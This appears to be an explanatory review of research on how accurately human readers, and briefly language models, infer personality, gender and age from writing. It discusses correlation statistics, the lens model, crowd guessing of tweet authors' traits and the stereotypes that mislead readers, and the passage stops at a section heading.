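# How accurately people and language models infer personal traits from text

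## What it means to infer a trait from text, and how accuracy is measured

Inferring a personal trait from text means forming a belief about a lasting characteristic of the writer, rather than a passing mood, from the writing alone. The trait may be demographic, such as age, gender, home region or income, or part of the writer's personality, such as how outgoing or anxious they are. People do this when they read a message from a stranger. Computer scientists have written programs to do it, in a field called author profiling, and general-purpose language models now do it on request.

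Researchers report the accuracy of trait inferences in figures like "80% correct" for one trait and "r = .30" for another. To interpret either figure, readers need to know what the task was, what blind guessing would have scored, and who decided the right answer.

### Three tasks

Sometimes the writer states a trait, or nearly does. If someone writes "I left school the summer before the Berlin Wall came down", a reader who knows that the Wall fell in November 1989 can work out that the writer is in their mid-fifties in 2026. The answer is close to certain, but it depends on that one sentence, so the writer can remove the information by deleting it.

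When a writer hasn't stated a trait, a reader can still infer it from style or subject matter, because some topics, phrases and small words are more common among the young than the old, or among anxious people than calm ones. The result is a probability that holds over many writers and may well be wrong about a particular one. A trait inferred this way is also harder to hide than a stated one, because the writer can't remove the evidence by deleting a single sentence.

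Another task is recognising the individual who wrote a text, which researchers call authorship attribution. This requires something to compare the text with, such as other writing by the same person. It need not involve inferring any trait, though a reader who has the person's name can often look up their age, employer and home town. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of texts for which the first guess is the right person. Chance accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows, from one in ten with ten people to one in a thousand with a thousand.

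Real posts mix explicit statements, subject matter and style. A complaint about a particular tram line is subject matter, but it comes close to stating the writer's city. Still, success with one kind of clue is weak evidence of success with the others. A program that works out ages from graduation dates may be very bad at guessing age from style.

### The Big Five, and judgments by strangers

Most personality research uses the Big Five, a set of broad dimensions: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (which many papers score in reverse, as "emotional stability") and openness to experience. Each is a continuous scale, and most people score near the middle. Researchers usually measure the five by self-report, in which people fill in a questionnaire about themselves.

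Psychologists say that a judge who has never met the person is at zero acquaintance, and they call a brief sample of behaviour a thin slice. Someone who judges a stranger from a short post is at zero acquaintance and working from a thin slice. Much of the older work used faces and voices instead of text. *The Accuracy of Personality Judgment*, a chapter by the psychologist David Funder in a W. W. Norton textbook, describes a 1966 experiment in which undergraduates sat together in small groups for 15 minutes without talking and then rated each other. For three of the five traits, the ratings correlated above .30 with the criterion. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together on a scale from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.

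Some traits are easier to infer than others. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, pooled observers' ratings of 44,178 people. Reviewing earlier work on strangers, they put the typical correlation between strangers' ratings and self-ratings at around .30 for extraversion and slightly lower for conscientiousness. The other three Big Five traits emerged only when the situation drew them out. They suggest this is because extraversion is largely outward behaviour, which strangers can see, while neuroticism and openness are largely feelings and thoughts. Writing might change that order, since a diary exposes feelings that a person sitting silently does not.

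### Cues: the lens model

The standard model of how readers form these judgments is the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. The reader cannot see the writer's trait, only cues to it, such as long words or exclamation marks. Cue validity is the correlation between a cue and the writer's trait, and cue use is the correlation between the cue and the reader's judgment. A reader judges accurately by relying on the valid cues, in the right direction and by about the right amount, and ignoring the rest.

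*The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al., 2022) combined 31 samples, totaling 85,724 people, in which researchers had counted words with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that sorts words into fixed categories. People who swear more describe themselves as only slightly less conscientious (a validity of -.11), but observers treat swearing as a much stronger sign of low conscientiousness (a cue use of -.35). Observers therefore have the direction right but give swearing about three times too much weight. The cue use estimate is less certain because it comes from only five samples and 1,637 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from -.59 to -.10.

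Observers can also rely on an uninformative cue. Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that observers rate people who swear as less open to experience (-.16), though swearing has almost no relation to self-reported openness (.02).

The contrast is even larger when all the word categories are combined. Together they account for 5.1% of the variation in self-reported personality and 38.5% of the variation in observers' ratings, which correspond to correlations of about .23 and .62. A program that counts words can therefore predict observers' ratings of a person much better than it can predict the person's own questionnaire answers. Some gap is expected, because people answering a questionnaire can draw on their whole lives, while observers have much less information.

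Funder's realistic accuracy model breaks the path from trait to judgment into four steps. The trait has to affect what the person does, and the judge has to have access to that behaviour, notice it, and weigh it properly. With text, a more skilful reader, human or machine, can improve only the last two steps, and so cannot detect a trait that did not affect the writing.

### Correlations, and what .30 means for one person

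Because Big Five scores run along a scale, researchers score a judge by correlating the judge's ratings with the writers' questionnaire scores. To see what a given r means for individuals, suppose that ratings and scores both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and cut each at its midpoint. The chance that a person whom the judge puts in the upper half really belongs there is

½ + arcsin(r) / π

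with the angle in radians. For r = .30, arcsin(r) is about 0.305, and dividing by π gives 0.097. The judge is right about 60% of the time, against 50% for a coin.

The formula comes from geometry. One can build two correlated bell-shaped variables from two independent ones, and people plotted on the independent pair form a round cloud. People in the upper half on the judge's rating lie on one side of a straight line through the centre, and people in the upper half on the score lie on one side of another. With no correlation, the lines cross at right angles, and a quarter of the people fall in the wedge on the upper side of both. A positive correlation r widens that wedge by an angle of arcsin(r). Because the cloud is round, the share of people in the wedge is proportional to its angle. Only half of all people are in the upper half on the judge's rating, so dividing the wedge's share by one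 half gives the formula.

A correlation can also be converted into the probability that the judge ranks two randomly chosen people in the right order. East Carolina University's statistics notes, which credit this interpretation to a 1994 paper by Dunlap, give the example of fathers' and sons' heights. These correlate at .40, so if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% probability that Joe's son is taller than Sam's.

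Psychology textbooks often give a more favorable figure. *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (Rosenthal and Rubin, 1982) introduced the binomial effect size display, which converts a correlation r into a success rate of ½ + r/2. For r = .30 that is 65%, so Funder's chapter describes a judge at this level as about twice as likely to be right as wrong.

The two answers differ because they assume different kinds of data. Randolph and Edmondson (2005), in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*, reproduce the derivation of the display's formula. It starts from a two-by-two table, say treated or untreated against improved or not improved, with 100 people in every row and column, and finds the version of that table with a correlation of r. This works when there really are two kinds of people and two kinds of outcome, but extraversion is continuous. Many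 people are close to the midpoint, where a small error is enough to put them on the wrong side, and cutting both scales in half discards the difference between someone just over the line and someone far beyond it. The cut shrinks a correlation of .30 to about .19, for which the display's formula also gives 60%. Mõttus (2022), in *What Correlations Mean for Individual People*, points out that popular textbooks mistakenly apply the display to continuous scores. For personality, the right figure is 60%, or odds of three to two.

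The table below applies both formulas to some typical correlations, nearly all of them from Mõttus.

| Correlation | Where one finds it | Same half, bell-shaped scores | Binomial display |
|---|---|---|---|
| .15 | A parent's and a child's personality trait | 55% | 57.5% |
| .25 | Conscientiousness and job performance | 58% | 62.5% |
| .30 | A stranger's rating of extraversion and the self-rating | 60% | 65% |
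| .50 | Self-report and the report of someone who knows the person well | 67% | 75% |
| .70 | Two different questionnaires for neuroticism | 75% | 85% |
| .90 | The same good questionnaire, two weeks apart | 86% | 95% |

Swearing, with a validity of about .1, would sort people by conscientiousness correctly some 53% of the time. (Even that is generous in its assumptions, since counts of swear words are nowhere near bell-shaped.)

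A correlation measures only whether a judge puts people in the right order and spacing, so someone who guesses every writer to be exactly ten years too old still gets a perfect r of 1. It also depends on how many judges' ratings the researchers average, because averaging cancels out individual quirks. The supplement by Koutsoumpis and colleagues includes two studies with both self-reports and observers' ratings. These correlated between .21 and .41, depending on the trait, in the study with six raters per person, and between .03 and .13 in the study with one. The studies may differ in other ways too, but a panel's correlation should not be used as a measure of one reader's accuracy.

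### Percent correct, and the trouble with rare traits

Gender, age band and city are categories, so researchers usually measure accuracy as the percentage of guesses that are right. This percentage can mislead because it depends on how many answers are possible and how common each one is. Mõttus shows this with a fixed correlation of .25: predictions are right 58.1% of the time when people are sorted into halves, but 40.5% of the time when they are sorted into thirds. Comparing "60% correct" on gender with "r = .30" on extraversion therefore requires knowing the categories and making an assumption about the distributions.

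The base rate, meaning how common a trait is in the group, determines how accurate someone can be without reading the text. If 70% of the writers in a dataset are men, answering "man" every time is correct 70% of the time.

When a trait is rare, even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 7% of people have a trait, and a detector is right 80% of the time both for people who have it and for people who don't. Out of 1,000 people, 70 have the trait, and the detector flags 56 of them. It also wrongly flags 186 of the 930 people who don't have it. Only 56 of the 242 flags, or about 23%, are correct. A program that answered "no" for everyone would be right 93% of the time, compared with 80% for the detector, but it would not identify anyone who has the trait.

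The detector may still be useful to somebody looking for members of a small group, because a flagged person is more than three times as likely to have the trait as a person picked at random. The 186 people wrongly flagged would bear the consequences of that use. For half the flags to be correct, the detector would have to clear 94% of the people without the trait instead of 80%.

In diagnostic testing, sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom the test flags, specificity is the share of people without the trait whom it does not flag, and positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the trait. Moving the threshold for a flag can raise one of these measures while lowering another. Mõttus gives the example of a predictor that correlates at .25 with job performance and is used to pick out the top quarter of performers. Flagging everyone above the midpoint of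 the predictor identifies 62.8% of the top performers, and 31.4% of the flags are correct. Flagging only the highest 5% identifies 8.7% of the top performers, and 43.5% of the flags are correct.

### Who decides the right answer

All these scores compare a judgment with a criterion, the answer the researchers accept as correct. For personality, the criterion is normally a self-report, which contains error. Rau, Grosz and Back (2025), in *A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions*, give two reasons for this error. The short questionnaires common in this field use abstract statements that people can interpret differently, and many of the statements are flattering or unflattering, which tempts people to answer as they would like to be seen.

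Short questionnaires are also noisy. Koutsoumpis and colleagues list the published reliabilities, on a scale where 1 would mean no random error. A 300-item inventory reaches .90 or more on every trait, while a popular ten-item one, with two questions per trait, has a reliability of only .40 for agreeableness. The highest correlation anyone can expect with a noisy score is the square root of its reliability, so even a judge who knew each writer's true agreeableness would reach a correlation of only about .63 with the ten-item test. This kind of reliability figure understates the reliability of two-question scales, so the real ceiling is probably higher. The .50 correlation between self-reports and ratings by people who know the person well is a more practical benchmark. A program that reaches a correlation of .40 from text comes close to what a friend or spouse achieves, and the figure does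 not mean that the program is 40% accurate.

Since no single criterion is good enough, Connelly and Ones propose that an accurate judgment should agree with other judges, agree with the person's self-report and predict what the person does. Some researchers do use several criteria. Kosinski, Stillwell and colleagues built a model on the Facebook posts of 66,732 users and tested it on 4,824 others, comparing its scores with self-reports, reports by people who knew the users and outside measures. Testing on new people matters because a model can fit the quirks of the people it learned from.

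Agreement among judges is the weakest of the three criteria when used alone. In an experiment by Funder and Melinda Blackman, judges watched between 5 and 30 minutes of videotaped conversation. As the judges saw more, their agreement with the person's self-description rose from .21 to .27, while their agreement with each other barely changed, from .24 to .26. Funder attributes this to stereotypes the judges shared from the start, which let them agree with each other while being largely wrong.

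This matters for any study whose correct answers come from people who read the same text as the program. Scoring against such labels measures whether the program agrees with those readers. That may be close enough to the truth when the writer has nearly stated the fact. But when the readers were guessing from style, a program can score highly by sharing their prejudices, and the gap between 38.5% and 5.1% in the word-count data suggests how much this could inflate its score. Human readers supplied the labels in this way for the best-known test of language models on Reddit posts. Asking the writers is better but still imperfect, because people lie about their age online, and those who give it in a profile may also drop more hints in their posts than those who don't.

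## Strangers judging personality from a short piece of writing

Psychologists test how well strangers judge personality from writing by giving them texts by people who have also filled in a Big Five questionnaire. *Perceptions of personality in text-based media and OSN* (Tskhay and Rule, 2014) combined 30 studies of this kind, in which 1,268 judges rated 3,599 people. Nine of the studies used written text, and the other 21 used profiles on online social networks (the "OSN" of the title), which usually include photographs.

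The table below gives accuracy and consensus. The studies measured accuracy against the writer's self-report, which some combined with ratings from people who knew the writer. Consensus is the correlation between one judge's ratings and those of the other judges.

| Trait | Accuracy, written text (95% interval) | Consensus, written text | Accuracy, network profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .33 (.01 to .65) | .30 | .42 |
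| Conscientiousness | .11 (.01 to .20) | .26 | .18 |
| Openness | .07 (-.05 to .19) | .21 | .19 |
| Neuroticism | .07 (-.02 to .16) | .21 | .11 |
| Agreeableness | .03 (-.07 to .12) | .26 | .21 |

(The figures are on a scale called Fisher's z, which is nearly the same as r at these sizes. The .33 for extraversion is an r of .32.)

Tskhay and Rule conclude that strangers perceive every trait except neuroticism accurately, but they base this on text and profiles combined. For text alone, only the intervals for extraversion and conscientiousness exclude zero, each by just .01. The extraversion interval is wide because the nine studies disagree. True accuracy seems to vary across them with a standard deviation of about .41, which is larger than the average of .33, so the average is a poor guide to how accurately strangers will judge extraversion from a new set of essays.

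Strangers judged every trait more accurately from profiles than from text. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only nine text studies, the comparison could easily have missed a real one. Similarly, Neuroscience News reports that in a Cornell University study of Facebook status updates, viewers judged the writers more accurately from updates with multimedia content than from text alone.

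A better-known figure for first impressions is r = .39, from a 1992 meta-analysis by Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal, who coined the term "thin slice". According to *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings* (Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe, 2022), the evidence came from faces, speech, body movement and voices, and the judges were predicting outcomes such as how effective a teacher was or whether a patient would follow medical advice. Little of this evidence concerns written text, and most of the outcomes were not personality traits, so the figure is not a general measure of how accurately people read strangers.

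### Agreement without accuracy

Tskhay and Rule calculated accuracy for text from the average rating of a whole panel, but consensus for a single judge, so comparing the two figures directly makes the judges look more accurate than they are. One person reading alone will usually be less accurate than the figure in the table.

How much less depends on the size of the panel and on how far its members agree. If each judge has the same accuracy, and any two judges correlate at c, then for a panel of n judges

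panel accuracy = single-judge accuracy × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)c) )

If each of n judges' ratings has a variance of 1 and any two judges' ratings correlate at c, the variance of the panel's average is (1 + (n − 1)c)/n. This is smaller than 1 unless the judges agree perfectly. The average has the same covariance with the writers' true scores as a typical single judge's ratings, so its smaller variance gives it a higher correlation with those scores.

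If a typical panel has eight judges and their consensus is .30, the multiplier is about 1.6, so the panel's accuracy of .32 for extraversion corresponds to about .20 for one reader. By the formula for bell-shaped scores, that reader would put a writer in the correct half about 56% of the time. The same calculation for conscientiousness gives 52%, barely better than chance.

Judges agree about who is agreeable as much as they agree about who is conscientious, but their pooled ratings of agreeableness have almost no relation to the criterion. If the average correlation of .03 is right, even an infinitely large panel would stay below .04, because averaging removes only the errors that judges don't share. One error they may share is a stereotype of how unpleasant people write.

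However, at least three of the studies that Tskhay and Rule included found that strangers could judge agreeableness from text. These studies used made-up stories, private essays and tweets, and their results conflict for nearly every other trait.

### Stories, private thoughts and status updates

In *Tell me a story and I will tell you who you are!*, Nestler, Egloff and colleagues (2010) asked 79 people to write a short story that included five words chosen in advance. Observers read the stories and rated each writer's Big Five traits and general knowledge. They agreed with each other on all six ratings, but were accurate only about openness, agreeableness and general knowledge. The researchers repeated the study with 126 new writers and got the same results.

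To get writing that was as private as possible, Holleran and Mehl (2008), in *Let me read your mind*, had 90 students sit alone for 20 minutes and type whatever came into their minds, promising them anonymity. Nine judges read the essays and rated all five traits accurately. Jarrett (2008), in *What do your thoughts reveal about you?*, adds that accuracy was highest for agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, and that the judges did better with the essays whose content was most private. He doubts that the students typed everything that came into their heads, since they knew that psychologists would read it. If they did hold back, franker essays might have revealed even more.

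Judges could infer much less from tweets. For *You are what you tweet* (2012), Qiu, Lin and colleagues collected a month of posts from 142 Twitter users, an average of 204 tweets each, and removed pictures, links, profile details and retweeted text. Eight undergraduates read what remained. Their pooled ratings were accurate only for agreeableness and neuroticism, and a single judge's accuracy wasn't statistically significant for any trait.

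Sampling error probably explains some of the disagreement. With 79 writers, a correlation must reach about .22 to be statistically significant, and a study of that size would detect a true correlation of .20 only about four times in ten. Two studies of equally revealing writing could therefore easily produce different lists of "accurate" traits. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the results from the stories, because strangers judged the same traits accurately in both samples.

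The writing tasks also differed in what they allowed people to reveal. A story built around five given words gives its writer plenty of room to show imagination and vocabulary. In their summary of the story experiment, Qiu and colleagues list sophisticated, creative writing among the cues behind the judgments, along with positive emotion and an interest in other people. These are plausible signs of openness and agreeableness. Readers can learn much less from a story about whether its author lies awake worrying or pays bills on time, while someone who writes down unedited thoughts for twenty minutes may well mention both.

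The same words can also mean different things in different settings. Mehl, Robbins and Holleran (2012), in *How Taking a Word for a Word Can Be Problematic*, compared 90 people's private essays with recorded snippets of their daily conversations, and found that the links between words and traits differed greatly between the two. The word-count meta-analysis by Koutsoumpis and colleagues, *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, found similar differences between informal and more formal language. Anger words are a modest sign of low conscientiousness in informal language (-.15), but the link is weaker in more formal language (-.05) and may not exist there. Words about other people are a better sign of agreeableness in more formal language (.13) than in informal language (.05).

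Koutsoumpis and colleagues also ran their own article through the word-counting program, as a joke. A third of its words had more than six letters, which is supposed to suggest high openness. But psychology journal articles are full of long words whoever writes them. A reader can learn something from a writer's use of long words only by comparing it with other people's in the same situation.

A study of Chinese social media posts shows the gap between one judge and many most clearly. Wu and Zheng (2019), in *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, asked 123 students for their latest 20 status updates on the social networks WeChat or QQ. The researchers removed names, profile pictures, comments and likes, and 14 to 16 other students rated each person.

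| Trait | Accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .15 | .27 |
| Agreeableness | .15 | .23 |
| Neuroticism | .15 | .27 |
| Openness | .09 | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | .07 | .17 |

The panel's figure for conscientiousness falls just short of statistical significance. For extraversion, the average consensus across the eight groups of judges was .29. At that level of consensus, the pooling formula predicts a rise from .15 for a single judge to about .26 for a panel of 15. The observed figure for the panel was .27.

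Unlike the Twitter users, these students revealed a little about all five traits. But their updates included photographs and shared music and articles, so the experiment can't show how much the words contributed. Wu and Zheng suggest this extra material as a reason the results differed from those for tweets. The experiment is better evidence about social media posts as people normally see them than about text alone.

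Wu and Zheng also asked the students how they would like to come across. On average, the students wanted to seem more conscientious and more open than they rated themselves. Once the researchers controlled for the students' self-ratings, the desired impression had no detectable effect on the judges' ratings of four traits. For extraversion, students who wanted to seem more extraverted were rated slightly less so.

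The students had a fair idea of how they appeared on most traits, with correlations of .28 to .30 between their guesses and the panel's ratings. For openness, the correlation was only .10. Openness was also the trait on which the impression they expected to make correlated most strongly with the one they hoped to make, at .74. People may still be able to disguise themselves in writing, since the updates were ordinary posts to friends who knew the students offline, and nobody had asked the students to play a part.

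### Whether more text helps

Longer texts should be easier to judge, but few studies have tested this directly. When Murphy and Hall (2021) reviewed research on thin slices in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, they knew of only one study that had varied the length of a text. Judith Hall and three colleagues had divided college students' two-page personal narratives into fifths and measured how accurately readers judged the writers' Big Five traits from each fifth alone and from progressively longer portions.

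For extraversion, agreeableness and openness, readers generally did better with more text. For neuroticism, they did worse with the whole narrative than with any shorter portion that started from the beginning. The final fifth caused the drop, because readers who saw it alone judged neuroticism with no accuracy, and a passage that doesn't reflect a trait can dilute the evidence from passages that do. Perhaps students tend to end a personal story on a calm or hopeful note whether or not they are anxious.

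The effect of length also depends on the trait in studies of video. In one that Murphy and Hall describe, judges watched clips lasting from five seconds to five minutes. Longer clips improved accuracy for extraversion and conscientiousness, but not steadily for neuroticism or openness. Judges were already better than chance after five seconds on every trait except agreeableness, and lengthening the clips from one minute to five improved accuracy little.

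Ambady and Rosenthal found no relation between the length of a slice and its predictive power. But as Murphy and Hall point out, the comparison was between different studies, so the short and long slices also differed in who the people were and what the judges were predicting. These differences could have hidden a real effect of length.

The kind of text seems to matter at least as much as the amount. Judges could assess all five traits from 20 minutes of stream-of-consciousness writing, which at ordinary typing speeds comes to well under a thousand words. Judges in Qiu and colleagues' study could assess only two traits from tweets, even though the Twitter users wrote 2,363 words each on average. Length probably helps when the kind of writing stays the same, since Koutsoumpis and colleagues found that the links between words and traits were mostly stronger in longer texts.

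### Where readers go wrong

In the lens model, a judgment can be bad because the text contains few valid cues or because readers use the wrong ones. The word-count data suggest that both happen. Of the 260 possible links between 52 word categories and five traits, Koutsoumpis and colleagues found only 20 in which the category was related both to people's own descriptions of their personality and to observers' ratings of them. They call these 20 the "kernel of truth".

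Even the valid cues are weak. The strongest correlation between a single cue and self-reported personality is -.14, between anger words and agreeableness. Someone who used that cue alone to sort writers into a more agreeable half and a less agreeable half would be right about 54% of the time, on the generous assumption that the word counts follow a bell curve. The strongest cue for extraversion, words about other people, has a correlation of just .08.

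The next table takes the word category that observers rely on most for each trait and compares it with the category's validity.

| Trait | Category with the strongest link to observers' ratings | Cue use | Cue validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Total number of words | .18 | .07 |
| Conscientiousness | Swearing | -.35 | -.11 |
| Extraversion | Total number of words | .31 | .03 |
| Agreeableness | Swearing | -.39 | -.10 |
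| Emotional stability | "I", "me" and "my" | -.29 | -.10 |

In every row, as with swearing and conscientiousness, observers have the direction right but give the cue too much weight. If swearing were the only thing connecting a writer's agreeableness with observers' ratings of it, the correlation between the two would be the product of the two links, .10 × .39, or about .04. That is close to the .03 accuracy Tskhay and Rule found for agreeableness in text. The match may be a coincidence, since observers use other cues too, but it shows how judges can agree with each other because they all notice the swearing, and still learn very little.

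Observers also miss other signs of agreeableness. People who describe themselves as agreeable write slightly more about family (.07) and home (.07), and use "we" slightly more often (.07). Observers give no weight to "we" or to words about home, and if anything they rate people who mention family as slightly less agreeable (-.05). Each cue is weak alone, but a reader who combined them would have better evidence than one who looked only for bad language.

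Observers sometimes get the direction of a relationship wrong. They rate people who use tentative words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps", as more conscientious (.13), although such people describe themselves as slightly less so (-.06). Observers may mistake indecision for care and precision. They also associate angry words with extraversion (.17), but extraverts and introverts use them about equally often.

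The explanation for the extraversion row is that the number of words a person produces is a decent sign of extraversion in speech, with a validity of about .23, but not in writing, where it is .03. A talkative stranger is probably outgoing, but someone who writes a long e-mail may have a complicated problem to describe. It's hard to know how often readers mistake length for a sign of extraversion, because some of the few samples with observers' ratings were of speech, where the cue works.

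Observers also rely heavily on subject matter and emotional tone. Content words, such as those for anger or work, account for about 29% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 5% for grammatical words such as articles and pronouns. For self-reported personality, content words account for about 4% of the variation and grammatical words about 1%. Readers therefore lose little by ignoring grammatical words, which reveal little about personality even when a program counts them perfectly.

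The lens model can also give a rough limit on what readers could learn from word categories alone. If observers weighted the categories exactly right relative to one another, and nothing else in the text connected their ratings with the trait, their accuracy would be about .14, the product of the two correlations given earlier for all the categories together (.23 with self-reports and .62 with observers' ratings). This is an average over many kinds of text, and the figure will be higher for some. When readers clearly beat .14, they are probably using something that a word count can't capture, such as what the writer did and how they felt about it. This may be why private essays are comparatively easy to judge. For example, a sentence about dreading a phone call all morning is good evidence of anxiety, even if none of its words would stand out in a count.

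### Who judges text well

If some of the information about personality is in the meaning of the text, better readers should be able to extract more of it. *Individual Differences in Accurately Judging Personality From Text* (2016) reports six studies that tested this. Participants from psychology courses and the internet judged Big Five traits from first-person excerpts, took other ability tests and answered questionnaires about themselves.

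The more accurate judges were more likely to be women. They also tended to be more agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic and less dominant, even after the researchers controlled for gender. They scored higher on concern for other people's feelings, said they paid more attention to personality in daily life, and read more for pleasure, especially fiction.

The studies can't establish that reading novels teaches people to understand strangers, because people who are already curious about others may be drawn to novels. People who knew more words tended to judge strangers better, but people with higher scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, did not, so the skill doesn't seem to be general academic ability.

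People who were good at judging personality from text did not do better on tests that asked them to judge personality and emotion from sight and sound. Someone known for reading people well in person may therefore be no better than others at judging them from their emails.

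## Crowds guessing gender and age from tweets

Strangers can infer gender and age from text much more accurately than personality. A single reader correctly judges whether a writer is above or below the median in extraversion perhaps 56% of the time, but can tell from 20 tweets whether a man or a woman wrote them about 75% of the time. Guesses about gender and age can also be checked more reliably, since a year of birth, unlike a personality score, doesn't depend on how someone interprets a questionnaire.

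Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, paid American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, two cents for each guess at a Twitter user's gender or age. The gender task used 2,607 users who had stated their gender on another public profile, and the age task used 826 who had given their year of birth in a survey. For each guess, a worker saw 20 tweets drawn at random from 100 by the same user, with links and other people's usernames disguised. Nine workers judged each user and rated their confidence. Altogether, 1,083 people guessed gender and 691 guessed age. To catch careless workers, the researchers included some users who stated the answer outright, and they discarded the work of anyone who got two of these wrong.

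In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) had earlier turned the same task into an online game in Dutch. They collected 41,989 usable guesses about 200 Twitter users, or about 210 per user. Everyone guessing about a given user saw the same 20 to 40 of that user's tweets. Hired annotators had determined each user's sex and age from tweets, profiles and accounts on other sites.

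| | American workers | Dutch players |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, one reader | 75.7% correct | 71% correct |
| Gender, majority vote | 85.8% correct | 84% correct |
| Age, one reader | 7.3 years off | 5.8 years off |
| Age, average guess | 6.1 years off | 4.8 years off |

(The Dutch figures for one reader come from players who made at least seven guesses.)

Answering "woman" every time would have been right about 52% of the time in the American sample and 51% in the Dutch one. For age, guessing the American sample's average for everyone would have been 8.6 years off. Compared with that, one worker reduced the error by only 15%, and nine workers together reduced it by 30%. The Dutch players made smaller errors, but they may not have been better judges, because the two samples had different mixes of ages and 60% of the users in the game were under 20.

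### Confidence

The American workers were somewhat more confident when they were right about gender, averaging 3.47 on a five-point scale for correct guesses and 2.84 for wrong ones. But they were about equally accurate whether their average confidence in a user's gender was 1 or 3. For age, the correlation between a worker's confidence and the size of the error was -.11, so confidence accounted for about 1% of the variation in error.

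An earlier study, *Analyzing crowdsourced assessment of user traits through Twitter posts* (Flekova, Giorgi and colleagues, 2015), compared workers by gender and age. Women guessed gender correctly about 75% of the time, compared with about 73% for men, and were more confident. When guessing age, workers in their thirties were the most accurate and the least confident. Those aged 18 to 22 and those over 40 were the most confident and the least accurate, although the groups' average confidence differed by only about a quarter of a point.

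### The words that misled readers

To find out what misled the workers, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues looked for words that were related to the workers' guesses even after controlling for the users' real gender or age. The table lists the main stereotypes, with one example of each. The last two columns show how strongly each example correlated with the guesses and with the users' real gender or age.

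| Guess | What prompted it | Example | With guesses | With truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Feelings, beauty, shopping, housework | "hair", "eyebrows", "dye" | .38 | .33 |
| Man | Sport, politics, business, technology | "ceo", "warren" | .24 | .16 |
| Older | Politics, business, news, longer words | "golf", "racing" | .28 | .09 |
| Younger | "I" and "me", slang, negative emotion | "school", "snapchat", "crying" | .26 | .05 |

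A follow-up by much the same team, *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"* (Carpenter, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues, 2016), listed the most misleading single words. Men were most likely to be mistaken for women if they wrote words like "love", "cute" and "you", and women for men if they wrote "sports", "war", "research" or "Ebola".

Carpenter and colleagues conclude that readers mostly exaggerate real differences instead of inventing them. The word "sports" fits this conclusion, since men do use it more. But the use of "research" and "Ebola" had a correlation below .01 with the writer's actual gender, so readers were relying on a difference that hardly existed.

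These comparisons are also weaker evidence of exaggeration than they seem. Readers guess entirely from the text, which only partly reflects a writer's gender, so even a reader who weighted every word correctly would make guesses that correlated with the words more strongly than real gender does. This could explain the gap for "love" (.34 with guessed gender, .25 with real gender) and part of the gap for swearing in the word-count studies of personality. The gap for golf is harder to explain without a stereotype, because its correlation with guessed age is more than three times its correlation with real age.

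Stereotypes about one trait can also affect guesses about another. When Carpenter and colleagues asked workers to guess whether users were liberal or conservative, 82% of guesses were right, but the users were unusually easy to place because each followed four prominent politicians from one side and none of the four from the other. The mistakes seemed to reflect gender stereotypes, as when workers mistook liberals who wrote about sport for conservatives. A program's estimate of each user's gender correlated at .14 with the user's real politics and at .21 with the workers' guesses. Women in the sample were probably more liberal than men, but by less than the workers assumed.

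Readers still use these cues even when there is no human writer. In *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), 1,060 American adults knowingly chatted with language models instructed to come across as anything from "very masculine" to "very feminine". One participant rated a "very feminine" chat partner as slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts made them think of a husband or brother. Some participants questioned their own reasoning. One woman who had treated football as a masculine cue added that she had watched a game herself the day before.

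### What pooling guesses can and cannot fix

As with ratings of personality, pooling guesses about gender cancels only the mistakes that readers don't share. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys the mathematics of majority votes. In the simplest case, voters make their mistakes independently. If nine such voters were each right 75.7% of the time, their majority would be right about 96% of the time. If 210 were each right 71% of the time, their majority would almost never be wrong. The real majorities were right 85.8% and 84% of the time, respectively.

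The readers' mistakes therefore can't have been independent. The readers were judging the same person from the same or similar tweets, and had similar ideas about how men and women write.

Suppose that 84 out of 100 people write roughly as readers expect, and each reader has an 80% chance of guessing the gender of any one of them correctly. The other 16 write in a way that readers associate with the other gender, and each reader has only a 25% chance of guessing the gender of any one of them correctly. The table shows how many of the 100 people a majority vote would get right on average.

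| Readers voting | Correct among the 84 | Correct among the 16 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 4 | 71 |
| 9 | 82 | 1 | 83 |
| 210 | 84 | 0 | 84 |

These invented numbers reproduce the Dutch results, although real writers vary by degrees and don't fall into two groups. Voting removes almost all the mistakes about the first group, and nine readers do nearly as well as 210. A single reader would judge four of the 16 people in the second group correctly, but a large crowd gets all of them wrong.

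Accuracy also levelled off quickly in the American experiment, where adding votes beyond the fifth made almost no difference. Some of the gain from adding workers may have come from extra text, since they saw different samples of a user's tweets. Nine workers together would have seen about 87 of the 100. In the Dutch game, everyone saw the same tweets, so the gain came only from combining guesses.

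Averaging guesses about age has the same limit. The nine guesses about each American user typically had a standard deviation of 5.6 years. If the errors were independent, averaging them should leave a random error of about 5.6/√9, or 1.9 years, yet the average guess was still 6.1 years off. The workers must have shared most of the remaining error.

The Dutch crowd misjudged the gender of 32 of the 200 users (16%). A program trained on users' real gender, not on the players' guesses, was also wrong about 21 of those 32 (66%), but about only 41 of the other 168 (24%). Many of the 32 therefore probably did write in a way that was unusual for their gender, and an unprejudiced reader might have misjudged them too.

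### Why older users seem younger

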